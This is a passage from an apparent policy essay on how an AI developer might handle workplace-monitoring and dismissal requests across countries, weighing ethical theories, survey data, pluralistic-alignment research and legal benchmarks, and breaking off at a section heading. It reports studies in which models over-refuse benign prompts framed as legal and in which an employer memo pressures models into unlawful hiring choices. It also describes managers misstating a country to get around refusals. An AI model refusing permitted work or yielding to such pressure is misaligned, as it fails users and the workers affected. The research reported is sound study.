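Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, made a more basic objection. They argued that nobody can establish universal norms by imagining what everyone would agree to, because norms become legitimate through real discussion that includes the people they affect. This objection is especially strong against an AI developer whose staff in California write rules for warehouse workers they have never met.

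Donaldson conceded much of the point in 2017, writing that he and Dunfee had neglected discussion with those affected and that good procedures should include employees' voices. Scholz and colleagues offer a revised theory in which a company relies on norms that it has publicly signed up to and that came out of real deliberation. These norms can rule conduct out, but the conduct they allow is not necessarily legitimate, so the company still has to work out the details with the people affected. This makes the theory less useful for making decisions, but also harder to use as an excuse, because a manager can no longer infer that a local practice is fine because no hypernorm forbids it.

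For a developer, the ILO convention's rule on human review is a promising candidate for such a norm, because governments, employers and workers negotiated the convention over two rounds. But the convention covers only platforms, and the American government voted against it, so it shows wide agreement rather than consensus. Donaldson and Dunfee also wrote for managers, who are closer to workers than a developer is. A developer can put the norm into its model's rules, but it usually depends on the employer to hold the discussion.

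### Scheduling and automatic dismissal

The table shows what each position implies for software that sets shifts and for software that dismisses people without a human decision.

| Position | Setting shifts | Automatic dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethical relativism alone | No conclusion about what a foreign developer should do | No conclusion |
| Follow national law | Help everywhere, within local rules on hours and notice | Help in Ohio; refuse in the EU, with narrow exceptions, and in California from July 2027 |
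| Follow majority opinion | Help in Malta, hold back in France | Refuse in all 27 EU countries; little evidence elsewhere |
| One rule for every country | Help on the same terms everywhere | Depends on the rule; OpenAI's usage policy requires human review |
| Donaldson and Dunfee | Help, and follow authentic local norms | Refuse everywhere if human review is a hypernorm; otherwise follow authentic local norms |

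Deferring to local expectations is easy to defend when a model schedules work. Software that draws up a rota usually does no serious harm, a manager can correct a bad one within days, and local people know best which holidays matter and how late is too late for a message. A model can follow Swedish expectations in Stockholm and Japanese ones in Osaka without wronging anyone. Even for scheduling, though, majority opinion would be an odd guide to whether the model should help. Low French approval of such software is hardly a reason to refuse a French café owner a rota, though it might be a reason to suggest asking the staff first.

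Deference to a country's acceptance still has limits, because scheduling software can also change a parent's shift with two hours' notice or leave no time for breaks. A hypernorm on health or rest would apply to these uses in any country, even one where people generally accept such software.

Automatic dismissal is different because the harm is serious and often hard to reverse, and the worker may have no chance to explain an error. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron argues that an algorithm should not be able to fire people for missing a quota and that workers need a way to appeal. These reasons do not depend on nationality. Even if Ohio law lets an employer delegate the decision to a model, that law does not oblige the developer to provide a model that will make it.

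Majorities in every EU country disapprove of automatic firing, so a rule against it would not override the majority in any of them. Their disapproval doesn't prove that the practice is wrong, just as Polish approval of monitoring doesn't prove that monitoring is right. Evidence from outside the EU is thin, so a developer that adopted the rule worldwide would have to rely on the reasons against automatic firing rather than on public opinion. It should also expect some employers to switch to a model without the rule, which means that in some cases the rule would not meet Tilley's condition that interference should probably help. The developer could still decline to take part in a practice it cannot prevent.

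The weekly scoring of messages lies between these two cases. People can lose their jobs because of it, and Poles and Germans disagree about monitoring in general. Polish approval is a modest reason to expect less opposition from the firm's staff in Poland, and it may affect how the model raises the subject with the manager. But it is no reason for the model to hide the scoring from staff, to skip hearing their explanations, or to treat an unread list of 40 names as grounds for a warning.

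## Choosing a default when the country is unknown

The manager who wants weekly scores has not said where the employees work, and the model may have no way to find out. Without a deliberate default, it will often guess the country, partly from the language of the question.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven American and Chinese models 60 short questions on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. With no other instructions, the American models assumed US rules in 29% of their English answers and 1% of their Chinese ones. They assumed Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese answers and almost never in English. When the researchers demanded a single answer, the seven models together used US rules in 74.5% of their English answers. Asking for a direct and concise answer had no such effect.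 An automated job that must return only a list of names resembles the demand for a single answer.

Ordinary questions produce fewer wrong guesses. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on real users' questions and found that about 9% of answers assumed an American setting when the question gave no location. The figure was 13% with web search, so searching does not solve the problem.

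Language is a poor guide to which country's law protects a worker. A manager in Munich may write in English because his firm does, and a Pole working in a German warehouse is protected by German employment law whatever language she speaks. A developer can choose a better default than guessing the country from the language, and the table shows how five possible defaults would handle the manager's request.

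| Default | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Apply the strictest law everywhere | Treats all staff as if they worked in Germany: no named scores without proof of need and a works council's agreement |
| Do what the operator says | Produces the list for all four countries unless the firm's instructions forbid it |
| Follow average opinion | Refuses in all four countries if it goes by the EU average; has no comparable figure for Japan or the United States |
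| Ask first | Asks where the staff work and under what conditions, then decides for each country |
| Hold a fixed floor, with conditions above it | Scores messages in any country if the firm meets certain conditions, but never lets unread scores lead to warnings |

### The strictest law everywhere

This default can be applied without knowing where anyone works, and a model that follows it would rarely help an employer break a law that the developer had taken into account. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar for one practice, since their worldwide bans on inferring workers' emotions are at least as strict as the EU's.

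Extending this to every kind of oversight is much harder, because no country is the strictest on everything. A model that combined the strictest rules from different places would enforce a set of rules that no legislature has passed. For example, Germany is strict about who must agree to monitoring, Japanese courts are strict about dismissing people for a low ranking, and from January 2027 California will be strict about inferring emotions from typed messages.

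Parts of that code would make no sense abroad. An employer in Ohio, for example, typically has no works council whose agreement it could seek. If it set one up, it might break American labour law, which forbids employers to dominate or finance labour organisations. The code would also tighten everywhere whenever one country or state tightened its own law, so a new law in California could change what a manager in Osaka may ask the model to do. Employers who found the model useless for lawful work could switch to another, and their staff would then lose whatever protection the first model had offered.

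### The operator's instructions

The firm normally knows where its staff work, which of its companies makes the decision and whether a works council has agreed. It also answers for the decision in court. These are good reasons to listen to the operator. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats following an organisation's own policy as one way for a model to serve people with different values. The paper adds that the model must apply the policy, not just imitate its results. In one of the areas it tested, models that followed the policy to very different degrees produced similarly accurate output. A firm that checked only the final list of names could therefore miss that the model had judged people by another standard.

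This default works badly when the operator has said nothing relevant, which is probably usual. If the standing instructions are only to help managers with personnel questions and keep answers short, the model lists the lowest-scoring tenth in all four countries. The operator may also be a software vendor that knows no more than the model about where the staff work, and the employees usually have no say in the instructions. Where scoring is lawful, an explicit instruction can reasonably settle how the model scores messages, but an operator's silence is not evidence that anyone has considered the question.

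### Average opinion: a worked example

A developer that didn't want to rely on legislators or employers might follow public opinion instead. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, suggest the average of human opinion as a plausible target, since no model can match every country at once.

The table uses Eurobarometer figures on monitoring to give a rough idea of what following opinion would achieve. It covers the four countries with the highest positive shares and the four with the lowest, weighted equally. The model is assumed to be able only to help or refuse, and everyone who was not positive is counted as opposed. The last three columns show the share of people whose view the model would go against.

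| | Positive | Always help | Always refuse | Follow each country's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 63% | 37% | 63% | 37% (help) |
| Poland | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% (either) |
| Latvia | 47% | 53% | 47% | 47% (refuse) |
| Romania | 47% | 53% | 47% | 47% (refuse) |
| France | 19% | 81% | 19% | 19% (refuse) |
| Denmark | 19% | 81% | 19% | 19% (refuse) |
| Sweden | 17% | 83% | 17% | 17% (refuse) |
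| Germany | 14% | 86% | 14% | 14% (refuse) |
| **Average** | **34.5%** | **65.5%** | **34.5%** | **31.25%** |

Always refusing goes against the wishes of about half as many people as always helping. Following each country's majority improves on always refusing by only 3.25 points. The whole gain comes from Malta, because a country rule helps only where the majority wants something different from the default. The rule makes no difference in Poland, and in the other six countries the majority already wants the model to refuse.

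Rules tailored to each country still override the minority within it, such as the 47% of Latvians who approve of monitoring. In Poland, they override half of the people whichever way the model decides. Across these eight countries, nationality accounts for about 14% of the variation in answers, and the other 86% comes from disagreement within countries.

These eight countries overstate the benefit of tailoring the default to each country, because they are the extremes. Malta is the only member state where more than half of respondents were positive, and about one EU resident in 800 lives there. A special rule for Malta would reduce the population-weighted share of people across the EU whose views are overridden by about 0.03 percentage points.

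The sum treats undecided people as opponents. Across the EU, about 6% had no opinion. This hardly matters in Sweden, where 80% were negative. But if more than 6% of Latvians or Romanians were undecided, supporters outnumbered opponents there, and in Poland even a very small undecided share would be enough to favour helping. If 6% were undecided in each of the eight countries and the sum ignored them, tailoring would gain 4.75 points, which is still not much.

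It also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Across the EU, almost as many people viewed monitoring *very* negatively as viewed it positively at all. Giving strong feelings more weight could therefore strengthen the case for refusing, though this depends on how many supporters also feel strongly.

Following the majority also leaves out the law. Malta is the only country where following the majority clearly changes the answer, but the GDPR applies there as it does in Germany. A model that helped Maltese employers because the public approved might be helping them break the law.

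The most serious omission is the range of responses between helping and refusing. For example, a model could help only if the firm had consulted its staff. In every EU member state, most people thought it important to involve workers and their representatives when employers adopt new technology, from 65% in Portugal to 90% in Finland and the Netherlands. Support for more transparency in personnel decisions ranged from 62% in Portugal to 87% in the Netherlands. Some of these people would still object to the monitoring after a consultation, but countries differ far less over consultation than over monitoring.

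### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people who disagree with one another. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
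- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

Overton pluralism suits advice. If a manager asks whether scoring messages is a good idea, the model can explain why some firms do it and why many employees object, describe milder alternatives, and let the manager choose. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for advice partly because models often give confident, one-sided answers that sway people's judgement. Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless selection can present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. This approach also informs only the manager, since the employees never see the range of views.

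Presenting a range of national views doesn't settle what the model should do when it has to act. Decisions such as whether to score an employee's messages or dismiss her have no middle option.

Distributional pluralism is a particularly bad guide to action. A model that matched public opinion on monitoring would agree to 14% of requests in Germany and half of those in Poland, so a German manager could expect to get his list after about seven attempts. In the eight-country example, this model would act against the views of 38.8% of people on average, which is worse than always refusing, because it would randomly give the answer that the minority prefers some of the time. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn against this randomness where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, such as when testing a questionnaire before a real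 survey.

When a model has to act, steerable pluralism is the best fit of the three, because it produces one behaviour and makes clear who chose it. How well it works depends largely on what steers the model. A statute or an agreement with a works council specifies the behaviour fairly precisely, but the label "Polish" doesn't, because Poles disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues caution that steering by broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

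In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a developer also has to say whose preferences count. They accept that merging many views into one can be useful when a system has to choose an action, but they show with an invented example that a model can match an overall average perfectly while getting every group wrong. In the case of monitoring, a model that estimated that 50% of Germans and 14% of Poles approved would get the average of the two countries exactly right but both countries wrong. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that tested, country by country, whether models present the range of views people hold.

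### How well models represent national opinion

For many countries, nobody has published figures on monitoring. A developer could let the model estimate what people there would accept, but research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust such estimates. Most of this research uses the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, which cover matters such as trust, religion and politics, so its results are only indirect evidence about attitudes to monitoring.

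Models start out closer to public opinion in some countries than in others. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models with opinion in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the best average match, but no model was close to every country. The models tended to be closer to the United States, Canada and Chile than to Egypt and Myanmar. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" give answers typical of Catholic Europe. A model that tried to follow average human opinion from memory could therefore end up roughly following Catholic European opinion.

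Differences within countries matter too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of about 50,000 people in 30 countries, nearly all European. On average, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, and closer to richer and better-educated people. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how well a model matched a person. Adding 15 characteristics such as education, income and religion raised this to between 28% and 43%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

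Telling the model which country a person is from helps somewhat. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 survey questions as people from 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a person's age and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52. Adding further details about the person brought no consistent improvement. The models seemed to apply one assumption per country to everybody there, and their predictions for individuals were almost useless.

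Wang also averaged the real survey results of other countries in the same region, a method that needs no AI. This average was closer to the true national level than the better of the two models on 41 of the 42 questions. Larger models might do better, but a developer without a figure for one country should probably look at similar countries before asking a chatbot. Even that can produce a badly wrong estimate, for example if the developer uses German views of monitoring to estimate Polish ones.

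Training can make models more accurate about the typical answer while erasing much of the disagreement. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested 16 models and variants on opinion in twelve countries. The most accurate one kept only half the spread of real answers overall. For Nigeria it kept 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the wealthy Western countries in the study. Making the model's choice of words more random did not restore the spread. Such a model's answers make it look as if nearly all Nigerians agree, so a firm in Lagos that relied on it would learn very little about the employees who object.

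*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries, models simulated opinion more accurately in the richer and more technologically advanced ones. Changes that improved average accuracy did not always narrow the gap between countries.

A model that accurately estimates a country's opinions may still not answer in line with them. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that models gave for a country with the answers they chose when told to respond as someone from there. The two methods produced different most likely answers for 37% of questions. A model can also score well by luck. One model's answers matched Mongolia's better than almost any other country's, although it was trained on virtually no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

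The language of a request is a better guide to opinion than to which law applies. In the 2025 study, asking questions in the local language improved the match with national opinion in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. A model may therefore be able to infer something about the views of the people involved from a request in Polish, but not whether they work in Warsaw or Munich.

### Asking first

A model that doesn't know the country can ask. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has users select their location, then asks about other missing facts before it answers a legal question. Wang and Suresh recommend something similar for general chatbots. If the rules depend on the country, the model should ask which country applies, or at least state at the start of its answer which one it has assumed.

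To handle the manager's request, the model needs to know where the staff work, whether they have been told about the scoring, what makes a message good, and whether any works council has agreed. With the answers, it could help with the staff in Ohio, warn the manager that a Japanese court may not accept a ranking as grounds for dismissal, and decline to score the German staff until the firm has dealt with the GDPR and the works council. If it guessed the location, it would have no sound basis for choosing among these responses. When the language of the messages suggests a country, the model can ask the manager to confirm it.

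Wang and Suresh point out that a system becomes tiresome to use when it often asks for clarification. A café owner who wants a rota shouldn't have to answer a series of questions first. A sensible rule is to ask only when a likely answer would change what the model does. It usually wouldn't for an ordinary rota, but it would for a list of people to warn.

The manager can also lie about the country. Someone who learns that the model produces the list for "Ohio" but not for "Munich" may be tempted to type "Ohio", and the model usually can't check. Asking for the country still helps, because an honest manager may realise that he has overlooked the works council, and there is a record of the answer if a manager lies. Asking doesn't help with an automated job. Even when the country is known, a developer still has to decide what the model should do where the law gives no rule.

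### A fixed floor with conditions above it

When the country is unknown, the model could follow two minimum rules. It would never issue a warning or dismissal unless a person had read the evidence, and it would never help hide the scoring from staff. Both rules protect workers' chance to respond, whatever their nationality.

Above the floor, the model helps but attaches more conditions when more is at stake. A rota needs hardly any. For the weekly scores, the model could ask the manager to define a good message, show him the messages behind each low score, and replace the fixed tenth with a standard that everybody could meet. It could also draft the notice telling staff about the scoring.

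In Ohio, the firm would get its scores after taking a few steps that the law there doesn't require. In Japan, the same steps would leave it better prepared for court. In Germany and Poland, they would help the firm inform its staff and review decisions properly, but they would not prove that the scoring was necessary, and in Germany they could not replace the works council's agreement. A minimum standard low enough to use worldwide is too low for some countries, so the model still has to ask about location when the answer matters.

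The main advantage of this default is that it gives workers some protection even when the model knows nothing about the country. It works without opinion figures for Japan, and it allows responses between helping and refusing.

It also has weaknesses. A developer's staff would write the floor, and people elsewhere may reasonably ask who authorised them. The model can't verify that the firm has told its employees anything. Conditions can also turn into a standard paragraph about consulting local law, which managers learn to skip. Building a condition into the work partly avoids this, because a manager is more likely to read the messages if they appear beside the score than if the model only advises him to read them.

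Applying a floor and asking where the staff work is the most defensible default compared here, even when nobody is available to answer. Suppose the ranking runs every Sunday night and the standing instructions name no country. The model could summarise each team's workload without names, leave out teams so small that the figures would identify people, and say that it needs to know where the staff work before it scores anyone individually. Some legal risk would remain in Germany, but no employee would receive a warning because the model guessed the country, and the manager could add the locations to the instructions on Monday.

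## Adding country rules and testing them

Once the manager adds the staff's locations on Monday, the model can apply country rules to the weekly scoring. It still has to match each employee to the right country, find that country's current law, and work out which parts of the task it may do. Recent models answer questions about one country's law very well, but some make far more mistakes when a request involves several countries.

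### The procedure

The procedure applies to requests that could harm identifiable workers and whose answer may depend on where they work. A model can usually skip it when asked about an ordinary rota.

1. Establish where the affected workers normally work, and which company makes the decision about them.
2. Look up the practice and the country in a dated rule table.
3. Apply the floor: a person reads the evidence before any warning or dismissal, and the model never helps hide the oversight from staff.
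4. State the country's conditions, such as notice, consultation and human review, and do only the parts of the task whose conditions the firm has met.
5. Record the country, the table entry and its date, and who supplied the facts.
6. Ask for any fact that is missing. If nobody can answer, fall back to the default, which is a summary of each team's workload without names.

Each step can fail in a way that a developer can look for.

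| Step | Failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the workers | The model guesses the country from the language | The answer changes when someone translates the request and alters nothing else |
| Locating the workers | The model assumes American law | The answer mentions at-will employment or a US agency, though nobody mentioned the United States |
| Looking up the rule | The rule is out of date | The answer tells a German employer that the AI Act's high-risk duties began in August 2026 |
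| Applying the floor | The model treats a worldwide protection as a local custom | Human review disappears once the operator calls it a European rule |
| Stating the conditions | The model treats a duty to consult workers as a box it can tick | A bare "yes, we consulted them" unlocks the scores |
| Recording the rule | The firm routes its request through a lax country | The stated country changes after a refusal, but the employees' names stay the same |
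| Falling back | The model fills the gap with a guess | A scheduled job produces named scores although its instructions give no location |

### Locating the workers

The user's location, the firm's head office and the language of the request can each point to the wrong country. A manager in Ohio may supervise people in Munich, and a German firm may employ someone who works from home in Kraków. Personnel records are a better source than the manager's memory, so the operator could add each employee's usual workplace to the data before the model receives it. The model also needs information about which company decides on the scoring, because EU data protection law can apply to staff in Osaka if that decision is made in Hamburg. It also has to check who wrote each message, since the chats of American staff include messages from colleagues abroad, as they did in Meta's case.

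Wrong guesses about which country's rules apply already cause trouble. Wang and Suresh cite a report about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI tax advice based on American rules. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes, which warns that general chatbots bring in foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines.

A scoring rule from *WildSEEK* could help a developer detect American assumptions. If a question doesn't indicate a country, an answer fails when it presents American agencies, statutes or dollar limits as the norm. It passes if it says prominently that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules.

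When a model has the facts, it may quite reliably apply a written rule about which law governs. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave two models an accident case with links to more than one American state. Both followed the law in every condition, while human judges sometimes reached a different result. Employment across national borders is harder, because the law of the country where someone works and the law of the country where the company making the decision is based can both apply.

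### Keeping the rule table current

A rule table needs at least three dates per entry: when the rule took effect, when somebody last checked it, and when the next known change is due. If nobody has checked an entry for three months, a developer could treat it as missing, so that the model falls back to the default. Three months is a guess, but rules can change at short notice. Colorado replaced its AI law about six weeks before the old one was due to start.

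Whoever maintains the table has to look beyond labour codes. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) reports that New York's rule on written notice of electronic monitoring is in the state's civil rights law. Someone who searched only the labour law would find a ban on video recording in certain private places and could conclude that New York has no rule on reading staff email.

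Models can help by flagging new laws, but a lawyer should approve each change. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models incorporating amendments into a statute produced exactly the right text in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% with a chain of them. It also cites research in which outdated documents caused models to abandon correct answers, so using an outdated table can be worse than using none.

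### Notice and consultation

A model can draft a notice to staff, but it can't consult anyone on the employer's behalf. In France, a firm with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces means of monitoring their activity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents software that looks for unapproved AI tools on employees' computers, and accepts that such software is itself a monitoring device. It concludes that compliance depends on how a firm introduces the software, including telling and consulting workers and assessing the impact, rather than on the code. It does not claim that a notice is enough on its own.

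The same applies to the German works council in the four-country case. The model can draft a proposal for the council, list the questions its members are likely to ask, and translate the technical documents. It should withhold the scores until the firm supplies an agreement that names the parties, the date, the system and the permitted uses. An old agreement about introducing the chat software does not cover scoring what people write in it. The model cannot tell whether the document is genuine, but forging an agreement is a much bigger step for a manager than typing "yes".

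Duties to consult workers also differ in strength. French and Chinese employers must consult but do not need consent, while a German works council can block the system. A table with one column headed "workers consulted" would not show this difference.

### Records and routing

A firm that cannot get its list for Munich might type "Ohio" instead, or ask its American subsidiary to submit the request. Nobody seems to have published evidence on how often firms do this. Keeping a record of each request makes either workaround easier to notice, because an auditor can see that the same 400 employees were listed in Munich one day and in Ohio the next. The auditor can also compare the number of people scored in each country with the firm's headcount there.

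The record is itself data about workers, so it should contain the location, the table entry and the conditions met, but not the messages or scores. A dishonest operator can delete the record if no one else holds it, but if the developer holds it, the developer learns how its customers manage their staff, and some customers will resist that.

Recording the rule also lets the model tell the manager which law limited the answer, much as OpenAI promises to do when legal requirements make ChatGPT leave something out.

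### A table entry and the finished answer

The sample entry covers the practice the manager asked about, for staff in Germany. A German employment lawyer would need to check the entry before a developer used it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country | Germany, for people who normally work there |
| Practice | Scoring individual workers' messages and using the scores for warnings |
| Law | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 22 and 35; Works Constitution Act, sections 87, 94 and 102 |
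| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |
| Next known change | 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start |
| Facts to obtain | Why the firm needs individual scores; whether it has a works council; what the council has agreed to |
| Conditions | Proof of necessity, an impact assessment, notice to staff, agreement of any works council |
| Until the firm meets them | No individual scores; help with the assessment and the proposal to the council |
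| Even then | No warning unless a person has read the messages; no inferring of emotions from biometric data such as the voice |
| Unsettled | Whether a warning counts as a significant automated decision under Article 22 |

The entry keeps the law separate from the model's behaviour because they change for different reasons. A court ruling could change the legal fields, while a developer might decide to make the model stricter than the law requires. The field for unsettled points stops the model from presenting a guess as a rule.

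With similar entries for the other countries, the model can answer the manager's request for weekly scores and warnings for the lowest tenth.

| Staff in | What the model does now | What the firm must do to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gives no individual scores; offers to draft the impact assessment and a proposal to the works council | Show why it needs individual scores, and reach an agreement with any works council |
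| Poland | Gives no individual scores; offers to count each team's unanswered tickets instead | Show why it needs individual scores, complete the assessment, set out the monitoring in the workplace rules or a notice, and tell staff two weeks ahead |
| Ohio | Scores messages against the manager's written standard, with the relevant messages beside each low score | Define a good message and tell staff first; have a person read the messages before any warning |
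| Japan | Does the same, to find people who need training | Write the purpose into internal rules and tell staff first; have a supervisor identify a specific problem before any warning |

The model drops the fixed tenth in all four countries. For Ohio, it also leaves complaints about pay and conditions out of the scores, since federal law protects them. It removes messages that German and Polish colleagues wrote to the American and Japanese staff. If a company in Germany makes the decision for everyone, the GDPR conditions apply to the Japanese and American staff too, so those two rows become much stricter.

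The German and Polish rows differ only where the two countries' laws differ. More Poles than Germans approve of monitoring, but that does not affect the rows. In both countries the firm still has to show that it needs a score for each person.

### What models know about national law and norms

The earliest large test of this kind, *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), used 2,342 questions about laws and customs in 50 countries. Each question called for one of four kinds of response. The model had to point out a local rule that someone in the situation had already broken, cover several places when the question named none, decline to impose one group's rules on another, or simply answer. The eleven models tested chose the right kind between 27% and 30% of the time, little better than random guessing. GPT-4-turbo had generated the rules behind the questions, but it scored only 28.5% because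 it often failed to recognize when those rules were relevant.

By 2026, models' knowledge of a single country's law had improved greatly. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on identical facts under the law of China, California and Germany. Its 6,149 questions covered contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. In the hardest task, the model had to choose the right outcome for each jurisdiction from a pool of possible outcomes.

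| | One named country | Choosing the correct set of three outcomes | Matching every country to its outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

The scores are near-perfect partly because the researchers kept only questions on which three other models had agreed before lawyers reviewed them. But scores drop sharply in the last column, which measures the ability that the four-country request requires. Newer models may do better, but until a developer has checked, it would be safer to process each country's staff in a separate request that contains only that country's entry.

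The models were also weak at citing the law behind their answers. On a scale where 100 means citing exactly the right sources, the four models scored between 46 and 61 for single-country questions and between 19 and 52 for matching. A manager who gets a correct answer with the wrong statute cannot easily check it.

The floor presents a different problem because the model must recognise that some protections do not depend on the country. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao et al., 2026) contains 3,323 norms, of which 975 apply to everyone, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 belong to particular cultures, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. Of the 21 models tested, GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms as culture-specific, while six others classified at least 97% of all the norms correctly.

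Models that classified norms well still often failed to correct errors about them. Liang and colleagues also showed the models false statements about whom a norm applies to. The six best classifiers accepted the error, or made further mistakes when correcting it, in 40% to 42% of cases. Across all 21 models, classification scores had almost no correlation with this failure rate. The models did worst on statements that presented a universal norm as local, mishandling 44% to 87% of them, compared with 2% to 17% of those that presented a local custom as universal.

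Models do worst with statements like "human review is only a European requirement", which an operator might write. Country names can add to the errors. Several models mislabelled about 2% or fewer of the universal norms on their own, but attached a country to 14% to 22% of them when the answer options included one. A developer should therefore keep the floor out of the country table, where a model might mistake it for another local rule. The evidence is indirect, because the universal norms come mainly from ethics benchmarks and human-rights documents rather than workplaces. GPT-5.5 also both wrote the false statements and judged the answers, though two other judges ranked the models almost identically.

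Pressure from an employer can also lead a model to make unlawful choices it would otherwise avoid. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, asked 18 models to pick 25 job interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under American federal law. When the prompt contained only details of the job, at most 6.6% of any model's choices were unlawful. The researchers then added a memo with a company policy requiring interviewers to assess personal matters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful choices rose from 0% to 63.4%. Those of human personnel staff rose less, from 1.2% to 11.6%.

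Newer models were often much less likely to give in to pressure. When given a memo about an insurer's demands, GPT-4o-mini chose unlawful questions 41.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 0.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero throughout. A good score without pressure did not predict which models would resist it, so a developer has to test both with and without the memo.

None of these studies tests whether a model scores workers lawfully in several countries, so a developer would have to build its own test. CrossLex covers Germany but neither Poland nor Japan, and HireWatch leaves out state and foreign law. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten countries, each paired with its language. They include Germany, Japan and the United States, but not Poland.

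### Where the rules can live

A developer can train country rules into the model or put them in the developer's own system message, instructions that the model receives ahead of the operator's. The developer can also leave it to operators to include the rules in their instructions, or have the model retrieve current law when needed.

| | Accuracy | Upkeep | Auditability | Resistance to a misstated country |
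|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Good for habits, poor for recent law | Slow; needs new training | Poor; nobody can read the rule off the model | Some; the model can learn to question contradictions |
| Developer's system message | Good for a few short rules | Quick | Good if the developer keeps old versions | Some; the operator can't remove the rule but can supply a false location |
| Operator's instructions | Good for facts about the firm, uneven for law | Every operator must do it | Depends on the operator | None |
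| Retrieval of current law | Best, if the texts are dated and checked | Constant, but in one place | Good; a log can show the entry and version | Little; the system fetches the law of whatever country it receives |

Training works well for habits such as noticing a legal problem. In SafeWorld, Yin and colleagues trained a small open model on about 46,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It then chose the right kind of response 47% of the time. GPT-4-turbo did so 28% of the time when its system message told it to consider regional differences, and 33% when it was given the correct rules. But with those rules, GPT-4-turbo was more than twice as precise as the trained model in naming the rule that applied. These are old models, and the training questions came from the same process as the test questions, which favours the trained model. Still, the results suggest training models to notice legal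 problems and supplying the rules from another source.

Training alone is a poor way to teach a model law that changes. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked models about German statutes that had changed after the models' training data ended. The statutes covered fields such as tax, building and civil law, so the results apply only indirectly to employment. The table shows how often the model's conclusion was fully correct.

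| | Training alone | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

The filter took the date of the events from the question and searched only versions of the law in force on that date. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter. On questions governed by an older version of the law, web search did worse on older events than on recent ones, probably because it tends to return the newest text. A dispute in 2028 about a warning from November 2027 will need the rules in force before the AI Act's duties began.

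Retrieval does not ensure that a model connects each rule with the right country. In CrossLex, retrieval from a multilingual collection of statutes improved some answers, but the gains were limited when the score also counted citations. Training small models on the benchmark's own questions improved their citations much more.

A system message suits short rules that must hold everywhere. In HireWatch, a reminder of about 90 tokens (word fragments) that named the relevant laws cut unlawful choices under the policy memo by a median of 10.6 percentage points. Supplying about 1,700 tokens of legal text added almost nothing. The researchers put these reminders in the prompt rather than in a protected message, but the result suggests that developers don't need to paste whole statutes into every conversation. Legal language can also make a model too cautious. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context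 Refuse More* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused 13% of a set of German prompts about violence that it could safely have answered, and 54% when an introduction placed the task in a supreme court. Qwen 3 hardly ever refused either way, so the effect depends on the model.

The operator's instructions are the worst place to put country rules, although they are the best source of facts. The memo in HireWatch shows what can happen when a model accepts the employer's claim about what it must do.

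The most sensible division puts the floor in both training and the developer's system message, keeps the country conditions in a dated table that the model retrieves, and lets the operator supply facts but not change the rules. An operator could still lie about the country. The model can look for contradictions, such as staff supposedly in Ohio who start work at 3 a.m. local time and mention their *Betriebsrat* (works council). If it finds one, it should ask about the location rather than decide it alone, because an American team may well work European hours. A link to the firm's payroll would be stronger evidence, since falsifying payroll records has consequences of its own.

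### A test in which only the country changes

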